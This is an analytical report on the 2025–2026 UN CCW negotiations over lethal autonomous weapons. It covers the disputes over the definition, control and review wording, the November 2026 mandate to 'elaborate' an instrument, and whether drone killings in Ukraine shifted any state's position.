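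States disagreed over the word "lethal" until the last week. South Korea suggested adding "with lethal force" to the main sentence, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Panama replied that humanitarian law has no concept of lethality and also protects people from injury and civilian property from damage. The chair kept an earlier compromise, under which the name includes "lethal" but a weapon that can kill is not excluded from the definition just because someone uses it to injure people or destroy a truck.

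The more important argument was about an exclusion for weapons that people aim at a specific target or group of targets. Without it, the definition might include an ordinary guided missile that steers itself to a tank that a pilot has chosen. Ireland saw the exclusion as a loophole. The longer and farther a weapon flies, the less reliable the operator's original assessment becomes, because the people and vehicles at the target may have changed.

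Bangladesh was concerned that a "specific group of targets" might mean a category, such as trucks, from which the machine picks individual trucks. The wording "group of specific targets" would more clearly require a person to have picked each target.

The chair kept the first wording but read out an agreed interpretation on the last afternoon, according to a United Nations transcript. A specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular military formation. If the machine decides which objects within a category to attack, the definition covers that machine. Nobody disputed this when the chair invited comments. Such a statement carries less weight than words in the text, but later negotiators will find it hard to ignore.

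The chair also recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended it for. So if a drone has both a piloted and an autonomous mode, its manufacturer could not avoid the definition by advertising it as semi-autonomous. It is less clear whether the definition applies when the drone's pilot marks one particular tank. The drone can still choose a target itself, but the exclusion depends on what people chose for that attack.

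### The prohibitions

The December draft of the GGE on LAWS rolling text prohibited autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot otherwise be used lawfully. It also prohibited using autonomous weapons to attack civilians. Neither rule was new, but delegations still disagreed about the wording. Russia wanted to replace "it is prohibited" with "must not" in the rule on attacking civilians. The United States wanted the rule to refer to attacks "by means of" these weapons, because only people can attack.

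Another prohibition would apply when an attack's effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. The ICRC considered this essential because it puts the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practical terms. A commander would have to consider what the drone might do and how to confine it. The United States called the language unclear and said existing prohibitions covered the point. Since the rule applied only where humanitarian law required such limits, it would have clarified the law more than extended it.

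Human Rights Watch says the adopted text contains restrictions on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. France went further, telling the preparatory meeting that the report contains "clear prohibitions" and confirms the two-tier approach.

Under the December draft, states were also to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that armies could not use lawfully, except in small quantities for training and countermeasures. Türkiye asked the chair to delete this paragraph, arguing that humanitarian law governs how armies use weapons in war and that only special treaties, such as those on chemical weapons and cluster munitions, ban the manufacture of weapons.

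The chair removed the paragraph on Thursday. Some delegations would not accept "shall", because it sounded like treaty language, but "should" might have weakened existing duties. The United Nations transcript of that day shows that Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal but did not block the draft. Armenia also wanted a passage on the risk that buyers divert such weapons to others. As a result, the elements mainly address the use of autonomous weapons, not whether they may be built or exported.

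### Control without the words "human control"

According to the December draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to ensure that armies comply with international law. The draft recommended measures close to those that Human Rights Watch supports, including a responsible chain of command and a way to deactivate the weapon. It also called for a defined perimeter, with only military objects as targets.

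By September the order of the words had changed, and the chair, the United States and Türkiye all spoke of "control and human judgment". This wording requires a person to exercise the judgment, but the control might come from a timer or a programmed boundary. That fits the American refusal in March to accept "human control". On 1 September Human Rights Watch urged delegations to link the word "human" to both nouns.

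Governments can therefore accept the same phrase and still disagree about what it requires. Italy said that people can exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". Türkiye put on record that the phrase creates no standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant direct human control. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should still choose its own methods of control. A government that wants someone to supervise every drone could also accept the phrase, at least until negotiators have to write a binding rule.

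The chair said the adopted report includes measures for putting control and judgment into practice. Panama complained that it lacks some of the practical guidance from earlier drafts, and France said it also lacks limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission. Without such limits, a drone that finds nothing in a trench might extend its search to the next village. Türkiye was still explaining on Friday afternoon how it understood a paragraph on mission parameters, so the limits were probably removed in the last few hours of the talks.

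### Reviews, testing and accountability

The text became firmer on one point, the legal review of new weapons. The December draft said states "should" conduct reviews. By the last afternoon "should" had become "must", although the United States and Türkiye had objected to that word. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, so it accepted "must" on the understanding that each state would follow its own obligations.

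But the group did not agree on reviews of modified weapons. The December draft recommended a new review after any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. Russia considered this unnecessary because, in its view, the duty to review weapons already covered such changes. The United States preferred a narrower rule for changes that could make the weapon illegal or substantially change the circumstances in which an army may use it. France and the United States later listed the question as unresolved. For drones that receive software updates every few weeks, this may be the most serious gap in the practical rules.

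Delegations also argued about where to test autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September, the chair said he had adjusted the draft to limit testing to simulations, so that a battleground would not become "a testing ground". Russia proposed wording that mentioned simulations "in the operational environment", and the United Arab Emirates wanted tests to reflect the conditions in which an army expected to use the weapon. Limiting tests to simulations makes realism harder to achieve, because realistic tests need smoke, jamming and people who behave unpredictably, and these are easiest to find together in a war.

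Governments repeated the 2019 principle that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines. Türkiye supported this but said it was still unsettled who would be criminally responsible, and on what factual basis, when a weapon picks its own target. In den Bosch answered that he had included terms such as traceability, predictability and reliability because of this difficulty, but those terms were gone by the end of the week.

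### Was Human Rights Watch right about the cuts?

Human Rights Watch listed several losses and blamed them on "certain states, including Russia and the United States". The table compares its list with earlier drafts and with what delegations said.

| Reported cut | In earlier drafts | Who objected |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | States had to take the rules into account in the design, development and use of the weapons | Russia and the United States asked to delete this paragraph; Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates wanted narrower wording |
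| Ethics | The chain of command had to give ethical considerations due regard; still in the draft on 1 September | Delegations worked on this part in closed evening meetings, and Human Rights Watch does not name the objectors |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Absent in December, back by July and still in Thursday's draft | Russia and the United States objected to the paragraph; the United Arab Emirates had doubts about most of the terms |
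| International law beyond IHL | Compliance with international law, "in particular IHL" | The United States complained that parts of the text exceeded the CCW's scope |

The list is largely accurate, though more states sided with Russia and the United States than Human Rights Watch's short statement suggests. Panama, which wanted a stronger text, separately confirmed that the reference to ethics had been dropped. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

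Observers had already complained in January that the December draft lacked language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Acheson. The chair put the four technical terms back by July, and campaigners welcomed their return. Their later removal left the group no worse off on this point than it was with the December draft, but compared with the July draft, it lost what Pakistan called the "load-bearing connection" between human control and accountability.

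Pakistan explained why the terms matter. A commander can judge an attack in advance only if the weapon's behaviour is predictable, and that judgment is of little use unless the weapon is also reliable, meaning that it consistently behaves as predicted. After an attack, investigators need to trace what the system did and explain why. If a drone hits a bus, for example, a traceable system would have saved the image that triggered the attack, and an explainable one would let an engineer work out why the software misidentified the bus as an army truck.

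Russia replied that nobody had defined the terms or shown how armies would apply them. That is a fair criticism of explainability, because engineers have no agreed standard for explaining what a neural network does. It is a weaker objection to reliability, and the United States itself offered to include reliability tests in another paragraph.

The chair may have made a compromise harder. The July draft required the weapon's targeting functions to be "adequately" predictable and reliable. In August he suggested dropping "adequately" because some delegations found it ambiguous. Türkiye objected that no complex system, human-operated or not, can guarantee absolute predictability, and asked for the word back. France, Norway and Singapore had made similar proposals. Restoring the word would probably have satisfied Türkiye, but not Russia.

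Human Rights Watch's claim about international law needs a small qualification. On Thursday the chair aligned the paragraphs on lawful use and human judgment with the CCW's preamble, which refers to international law "applicable in armed conflict". He used the same phrase when presenting the adopted report. Many lawyers think human rights law continues to apply during wars, so the phrase could cover more than humanitarian law. It still leaves out peacetime policing, where the ICRC fears autonomous weapons would spread.

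The list also omits several provisions dropped from the text, such as the paragraph on manufacture and transfer and the reviews of modified weapons. The restriction to military targets was already gone by July. Even so, Human Rights Watch and Austria consider the adopted text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, although it fell well below Austria's expectations.

### Would the text have changed the 2024 test?

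The ten quadcopters would almost certainly fall under the agreed definition, because the unit chose only the area and left the choice of targets to the software.

If the unit had watched one Russian platoon for a day and then sent the drones to that platoon's trench, Ukraine could cite the chair's example of a military formation and argue that its soldiers had determined the group of targets themselves. But the phrase "everything it sees" suggests that the drones would also have attacked a medic or a farmer who had wandered into the trench. If so, the software was determining whom to attack, whatever the unit had intended.

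The chair's interpretation also helps determine whether the definition covers the drone used in the Zaporizhzhia strike. If an operator selected the petrol station and the software then looked for any propane tank, the software was choosing within a category and the definition covers the drone. If the operator had selected one particular tank, the exclusion would probably apply.

A weapon can meet the definition and still be legal. The elements would prohibit the 2024 test only if humanitarian law already prohibited it. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have been clearer, but the group did not adopt it.

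The requirement of control and human judgment would restrict the test but not necessarily stop it, for the same reasons that the looser American and Russian formulas would not. Even under the December draft, the drone's lack of a link to an operator would not by itself have ruled out the test, because the draft accepted a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism in place of a way for a person to switch the drone off.

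The test fits least well with the chair's wish to keep experiments off the battlefield. A unit that tries out new targeting software on enemy soldiers is doing what he wanted to prevent. But the clause on testing was a recommendation in every version he presented, so Ukraine could ignore it without breaking the law.

### How support for negotiations grew

While the group was weakening its text, more governments said they were ready to turn it into a treaty or another formal instrument. In September 2025, 42 states led by Brazil said in a joint statement that the draft was ready for negotiations. France, Germany and 12 other NATO members joined the statement, but Britain did not, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.

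| Date | States in favour | Of which CCW parties |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the March 2026 session | Over 40 | Not reported |
| End of the March 2026 session | Over 70 | Not reported |
| August 2026 | Over 70 | 66 |
| September 2026 | 76 | 70 |

The March figures come from Varella, the August figures from Stop Killer Robots (2026) and the September figures from Human Rights Watch. Most of the growth came in one week in March, three months before Kokhanovskyy's story became public, partly because a group of African states joined the call.

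The 70 parties ready to negotiate make up about 55 percent of the CCW's membership, enough to win a simple vote, but the CCW decides by consensus, so they cannot outvote the others. The other six supporters are not parties and have no say in the CCW's decisions. Governments that are ready to negotiate may still disagree on the result. Switzerland, for example, wanted a legally binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments, while campaigners wanted a ban on targeting people.

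The United States, Russia, India and Israel were among the main opponents of negotiations, according to Lex International, a Geneva-based philanthropic group quoted in The Express Tribune. At the preparatory meeting, India asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology. The United States wanted a multi-year mandate with more meetings and specialist subgroups, and said developing an instrument would require even more detailed legal and technical work. Türkiye had said on the last day of the talks that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

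South Africa thought it would be difficult to justify more discussion without a clear mandate to negotiate. Panama suggested that the parties should meet for no more than five days if they only repeated the last ten years of talks.

The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus on the "possible modalities" of the group's future work. That phrase could mean either treaty negotiations or another few years of discussion.

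## What did states decide in November 2026, and did the killings in Ukraine affect it?

On 21 November 2026 the parties to the CCW agreed to spend the next two years working out an "instrument" on autonomous weapons, and left open whether it would be binding. There is little sign that the 2024 test or the Zaporizhzhia strike changed any government's position. The wider war did affect the conference, because Russia held up the agenda in objection to the European Union's speeches about the invasion.

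### The October vote in New York

On 29 October, shortly before the conference, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The vote took place in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member. It was the fourth such resolution in four years, and none of them is binding.

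Voting for one of these resolutions does not commit a government to a treaty. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the 2025 resolution stressed the role of humans in the use of force and asked the CCW's parties to finish their draft elements "with a view to future negotiation". It noted the UN Secretary-General's call for a binding instrument without endorsing it.

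The yes votes rose from 156 in 2025 to 163 in 2026, but the first resolution had received 164 in 2023, according to Stop Killer Robots, so the rise was closer to a return to normal than a reaction to the news from Ukraine. The number of yes votes also depends on how many countries take part. In November 2024 the committee vote was 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions, as Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reports. A month later, 166 countries supported the same resolution in the full Assembly, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). In 2025 there were 5 votes against and 8 abstentions, so 169 countries took part in the committee vote, eight fewer than the year before. The share in favour rose slightly, from 91 to 92 percent, even though the number of yes votes fell.

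The 2026 vote total doesn't show how Ukraine voted. Ukraine had supported earlier UN resolutions on the subject, so another vote in favour would not indicate a change.

### What governments wanted from Geneva

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious proposal. They called for 25 days of negotiations over three sessions in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for the CCW's annual meeting later that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Their proposal listed no prohibitions or restrictions, but negotiators would have started from the elements agreed in September.

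New treaties under the CCW take the form of protocols, which bind only the countries that separately consent to them. Russia could therefore have let other countries write a protocol and declined to join it. It had less to fear from the legal obligations than from the political pressure a new standard would create.

On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the conference's committee on autonomous weapons, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, ending with a draft protocol. This added only five days of talks to the seven states' plan but gave governments an extra year to work out their positions. Schialer made the proposal as incoming chair, so it was presumably meant as a compromise and not Peru's national position.

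The United States proposed taking five years to work out a mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, dismissed the proposal and said that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. The cluster munitions treaty took about that long, but most of the governments that negotiated it wanted a ban, so it is a poor guide to how fast a forum that includes Russia and the United States could work.

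The positions of Britain, France and Germany are less clear. Bot Mutiny lists them, along with Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, among the countries that resisted a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. It also reports that European and NATO states said they supported or were open to a new protocol. Both statements could be true if the three governments were ready to negotiate but wanted to leave the legal form open. France and Germany had already said in 2025 that the draft was ready for negotiations, but Britain had not.

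### The fight over who may speak

For a while the conference seemed likely to discuss none of these proposals. The EU takes part in CCW meetings as an observer, although all 27 of its members are parties. It has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Russia wanted to stop it from doing so.

At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia accepted the rules of procedure on the understanding that observers would keep to their specialities and not accuse any state of anything. Russia said the decision on the rules would be "null and void" if they did not, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia also said this arrangement applied only to that meeting.

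By November Russia's terms were stricter. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks*, reports that Russia wanted observers to speak only in a single slot at the end of the day. If any party complained that an observer had become political, the whole slot would end. Ireland, which held the EU presidency, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States, Britain and Panama also objected. In the week before the Review Conference, two annual CCW meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war ended without adopting their agendas.

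Russia then blocked the agenda of the Review Conference on its opening day, 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules and worked informally all week. Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) quotes him as adding that many delegations increasingly see the EU as hypocritical, because it speaks strongly about Ukraine but says relatively little about Gaza or the attacks on Iran. According to Bot Mutiny, diplomats at the talks accused Russia of filibustering but thought the American delegates were looking for a text that everyone could accept.

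### The last two days

The consensus rule favors delegations that would be content with no result, because they can wait while the others make concessions. The CCW last restricted a type of weapon in 1996, though it added a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003.

Early in the week, a clear majority backed the plan for a binding protocol by 2028. The table shows what happened to the plan, based on *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Square brackets mark words that delegations have not agreed on.

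| Time | The draft mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The main parts in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law and add rules "where appropriate" |
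| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without that presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

By two in the morning, the majority had already given up its demand for a binding treaty. Russia reportedly objected even to what was left. The head of its delegation was said to have told others that Moscow had not authorized the delegation to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. Whether this was true or a tactic, nobody could change Russia's position by arguing in the room.

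Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and relies partly on what unnamed delegates said. But the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed the most important detail, that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report. In his headline, Løvold blames both the United States and Russia. He describes both weakening the text earlier in the week, but attributes objections in the last hours only to Russia.

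### What the mandate means

The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over 2027 and 2028. They argued all night over the verb, but earlier talks suggest it may not determine the outcome. In 2019 the General Assembly approved a Russian-led proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 it adopted the resulting binding treaty. In 2007 the CCW's parties agreed to "negotiate" on cluster munitions, but gave up four years later without a protocol.

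The word "instrument" matters more because it leaves the form of the outcome open. The cybercrime committee had to write a convention, whereas the new CCW mandate could lead to a treaty, a political declaration or a mixture of the two. A government that wants only a declaration can spend both years arguing for one and stay within the mandate.

It still goes further than the 2023 mandate, under which the expert group only had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". The parties are now supposed to produce the instrument itself. Thöni told AFP that the process should work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. Most supporters of a treaty want this two-tier approach, but delegations that oppose it can point out that the conference took "prohibitions and restrictions" out of the text.

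Even if everything goes well, binding rules will not take effect soon. A CCW protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it, so one finished in late 2028 could not bind any state before 2029.

Thöni called the result a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament after more than ten years of talks. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also called it a "significant achievement", but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. The Secretary-General had wanted a legally binding deal by the end of the year. In August, according to UNOG Newsroom, he and the president of the ICRC had called the conference the "clearest path available" to negotiations, but the conference did not agree to start them.

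Campaigners were disappointed. Stop Killer Robots said the mandate had been watered down, and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said it lacked the urgency needed when the technology was advancing quickly. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, called it an empty agreement that would drag out discussions for years.

A diplomat from a country that supports new laws said the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International. That seems about right. On the Monday, the conference might have ended without any decision on autonomous weapons, which would have left the expert group with no mandate for 2027. But the outcome also means two more years of talks in a forum where Russia can block the result again.

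### Did the killings change anyone's position?

A delegate who mentions a drone strike in a speech may only be illustrating a view their government has held for years. Better evidence of influence would be a government dropping an objection, supporting something it had opposed, or proposing a rule aimed at such attacks, especially if it explained why.

Delegates and campaigners talked about autonomous weapons as a present danger. Brazil's delegate told the conference on the Wednesday that they were "already in use", and Tegmark said that "slaughterbots are already here". Reuters reported growing alarm about their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The Associated Press reported activists' claim that such drones have already been deployed, but added that no widespread rollout has happened. Neither these remarks nor the Reuters, AFP and Associated Press reports on the outcome mention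 Kokhanovskyy's ten quadcopters or the three people killed in Zaporizhzhia. This is only weak evidence that nobody raised the strike, because news reports are short and delegates did much of the decisive bargaining behind closed doors, where somebody may well have mentioned it.

The governments and groups pushing for a treaty had made up their minds before the killings were reported, although the killings gave them a stronger example. Six of the seven states that proposed negotiations, all but Panama, had co-sponsored the General Assembly resolution of November 2025, seven months before Kokhanovskyy's story appeared. The UN and the ICRC first called in 2023 for a treaty by 2026. Campaigners had also been using battlefield examples for some time. Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* quotes Stop Killer Robots on Israel's reported use of AI in Gaza.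 A campaign text in Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* refers to reports of weapons with worrying levels of autonomy in both Ukraine and Gaza.

The best argument that the killings influenced states is that support grew after 24 August, when the New York Times published the Ukrainian findings about the Zaporizhzhia strike. In early September, 76 states said they were ready to negotiate. By late November, Reuters counted around 100 that wanted binding rules within a short time.

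However, the first figure counts states that had joined a specific call to negotiate, whereas the second is a journalist's estimate of how many supported binding rules. Supporters of a treaty were also lobbying hard. In September, at a New York forum co-sponsored by six governments, the ICRC and others, ministers and UN officials urged governments to begin negotiations in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The deaths in Zaporizhzhia may have moved some governments, but the figures cannot separate their effect from that of the lobbying.

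Among officials, the clearest change came from Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, who made a general appeal in June and then demanded a prohibition after the reports about Zaporizhzhia. But Deen reports that when Türk renewed his call for binding rules just before the conference, he cited the speed of technological change and the risk that autonomous weapons would soon be widely accessible. Türk can put pressure on governments, but he has no vote in the CCW.

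The killings in Ukraine may have influenced one part of the drafting, the expert group chair's attempt to keep weapons testing off the battlefield. He explained it nine days after the New York Times article, but nobody has reported that he had the Zaporizhzhia strike or the 2024 test in mind.

Ukraine had reasons both to want rules and to avoid them. It was the victim of the Zaporizhzhia strike, but one of its own units reportedly carried out the 2024 test, and some of its drone makers want looser restrictions. Bot Mutiny includes Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a new protocol. That position commits Ukraine to little, because Russia was likely to block a protocol anyway, and if one had emerged, Ukraine could have waited to see whether Russia joined before deciding. Showing that the strike changed Ukrainian policy would require an earlier statement in which Kyiv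 opposed a protocol, or an explanation linking its support to the deaths.

Russia, which Ukraine accuses of the strike, rejected binding rules before it and rejected even the word "negotiate" afterwards. The killings did not persuade the United States to support a binding treaty either. American officials said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that same week. Such an understanding could matter a good deal if the two governments turned it into policy, but they have many reasons besides Ukraine to be interested in the subject.

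The reports could also have made some governments less willing to accept limits, if their generals decided they needed such drones too. There is no direct evidence that this affected any government's vote or its instructions to delegates in Geneva, but it is at least as plausible as the hoped-for effect, that news of the killings would lead to a treaty.

### Through the General Assembly

No single country has a veto in the General Assembly, which makes it the obvious alternative to the CCW. It also includes more than 60 countries that have never joined the CCW. Their exclusion caused a rare protest on the last day in Geneva, when the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair. Egypt signed the CCW in 1981 but has not ratified it.

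The General Assembly has mostly held discussions so far. Its 2024 resolution set up consultations in New York, which 96 states attended in May 2025. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), many called for a treaty, and most of those wanted a strict ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. But the Assembly's November 2025 resolution only encouraged further exchanges and did not schedule any. Many governments evidently preferred to give the CCW a chance to finish its work.

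The General Assembly can do more, and has done so on other weapons. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. The Assembly also convened the 2017 conference at which 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons.

Several large arms exporters, including Britain, France and Germany, joined the Arms Trade Treaty because they had supported it from the start, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably fall between these two precedents. Many European countries might join, but Russia and the United States almost certainly would not, at least at first. Support for a treaty is also likely to be lower than the 163 votes in October suggest.

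### A treaty among willing states

The other route is for a group of governments to negotiate outside the CCW, as they did on landmines and cluster munitions. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited interested governments to write a separate treaty, and 122 had signed it by the end of the signing conference in December 1997. Norway did the same with cluster munitions in February 2007, three months after a CCW Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations. The participating states adopted a treaty in May 2008.

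A treaty among willing states could be quicker and stricter than anything the CCW is likely to produce. It could include the ICRC's ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which had no chance of consensus in Geneva. Negotiators could settle disagreements by voting, so one delegation without instructions would not hold up the rest.

But Russia, China and the United States stayed out of the earlier treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Ukraine joined only the landmine treaty, which it has since tried to suspend. If Russia and Ukraine both stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would bind neither army in the war where autonomous killing has been reported. If Ukraine joined without Russia, it would accept limits that Russia had refused.

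Even if Ukraine did not join, such a treaty could restrict its drones more than Russia's. The landmine treaty forbids its members to help anyone do what it prohibits. With a similar clause, European members could not pay for autonomous drones that target people or build them jointly with Ukrainian companies, while Russia would keep all the help it gets from China. Governments that support Ukraine would find that hard to accept and might ask for an exception like the one in the cluster munitions treaty, which allows members to take part in military operations with countries that have not joined. This exception would make the treaty easier to sign but would weaken it where it is most needed.

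Campaigners would also start with less evidence of harm than the campaign against landmines had. By the mid-1990s, mines had killed and maimed civilians in dozens of countries, and surgeons could describe the injuries to diplomats. For autonomous drones, campaigners can point to three reported civilian deaths in Ukraine. A ban before mass casualties would prevent more suffering than a later one, but it is harder to persuade an army to give up a weapon when most of the harm has not happened yet.

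Supporters of a separate process disagree about when to start it. Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people now have to go outside the CCW. Rauf thinks a separate process will depend on whether the CCW achieves anything meaningful in 2027 and 2028 and, if it does not, on whether the majority has the will to leave. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, recommended preparing a parallel process without waiting for the CCW to fail.

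The history of cluster munitions partly supports Herlofson's approach. The CCW's parties agreed to negotiate on these weapons only in November 2007, nine months after Norway began its own process, and the prospect of a treaty written without the reluctant military powers probably helped persuade them. But the CCW talks collapsed in 2011, when many members of Norway's treaty rejected a weaker CCW protocol that the United States, Russia and China were willing to accept. The treaty's members feared the protocol would legitimise weapons they had already banned. If a group of states bans some autonomous weapons before the end of 2028, its members may face the same choice over whatever instrument the CCW produces.
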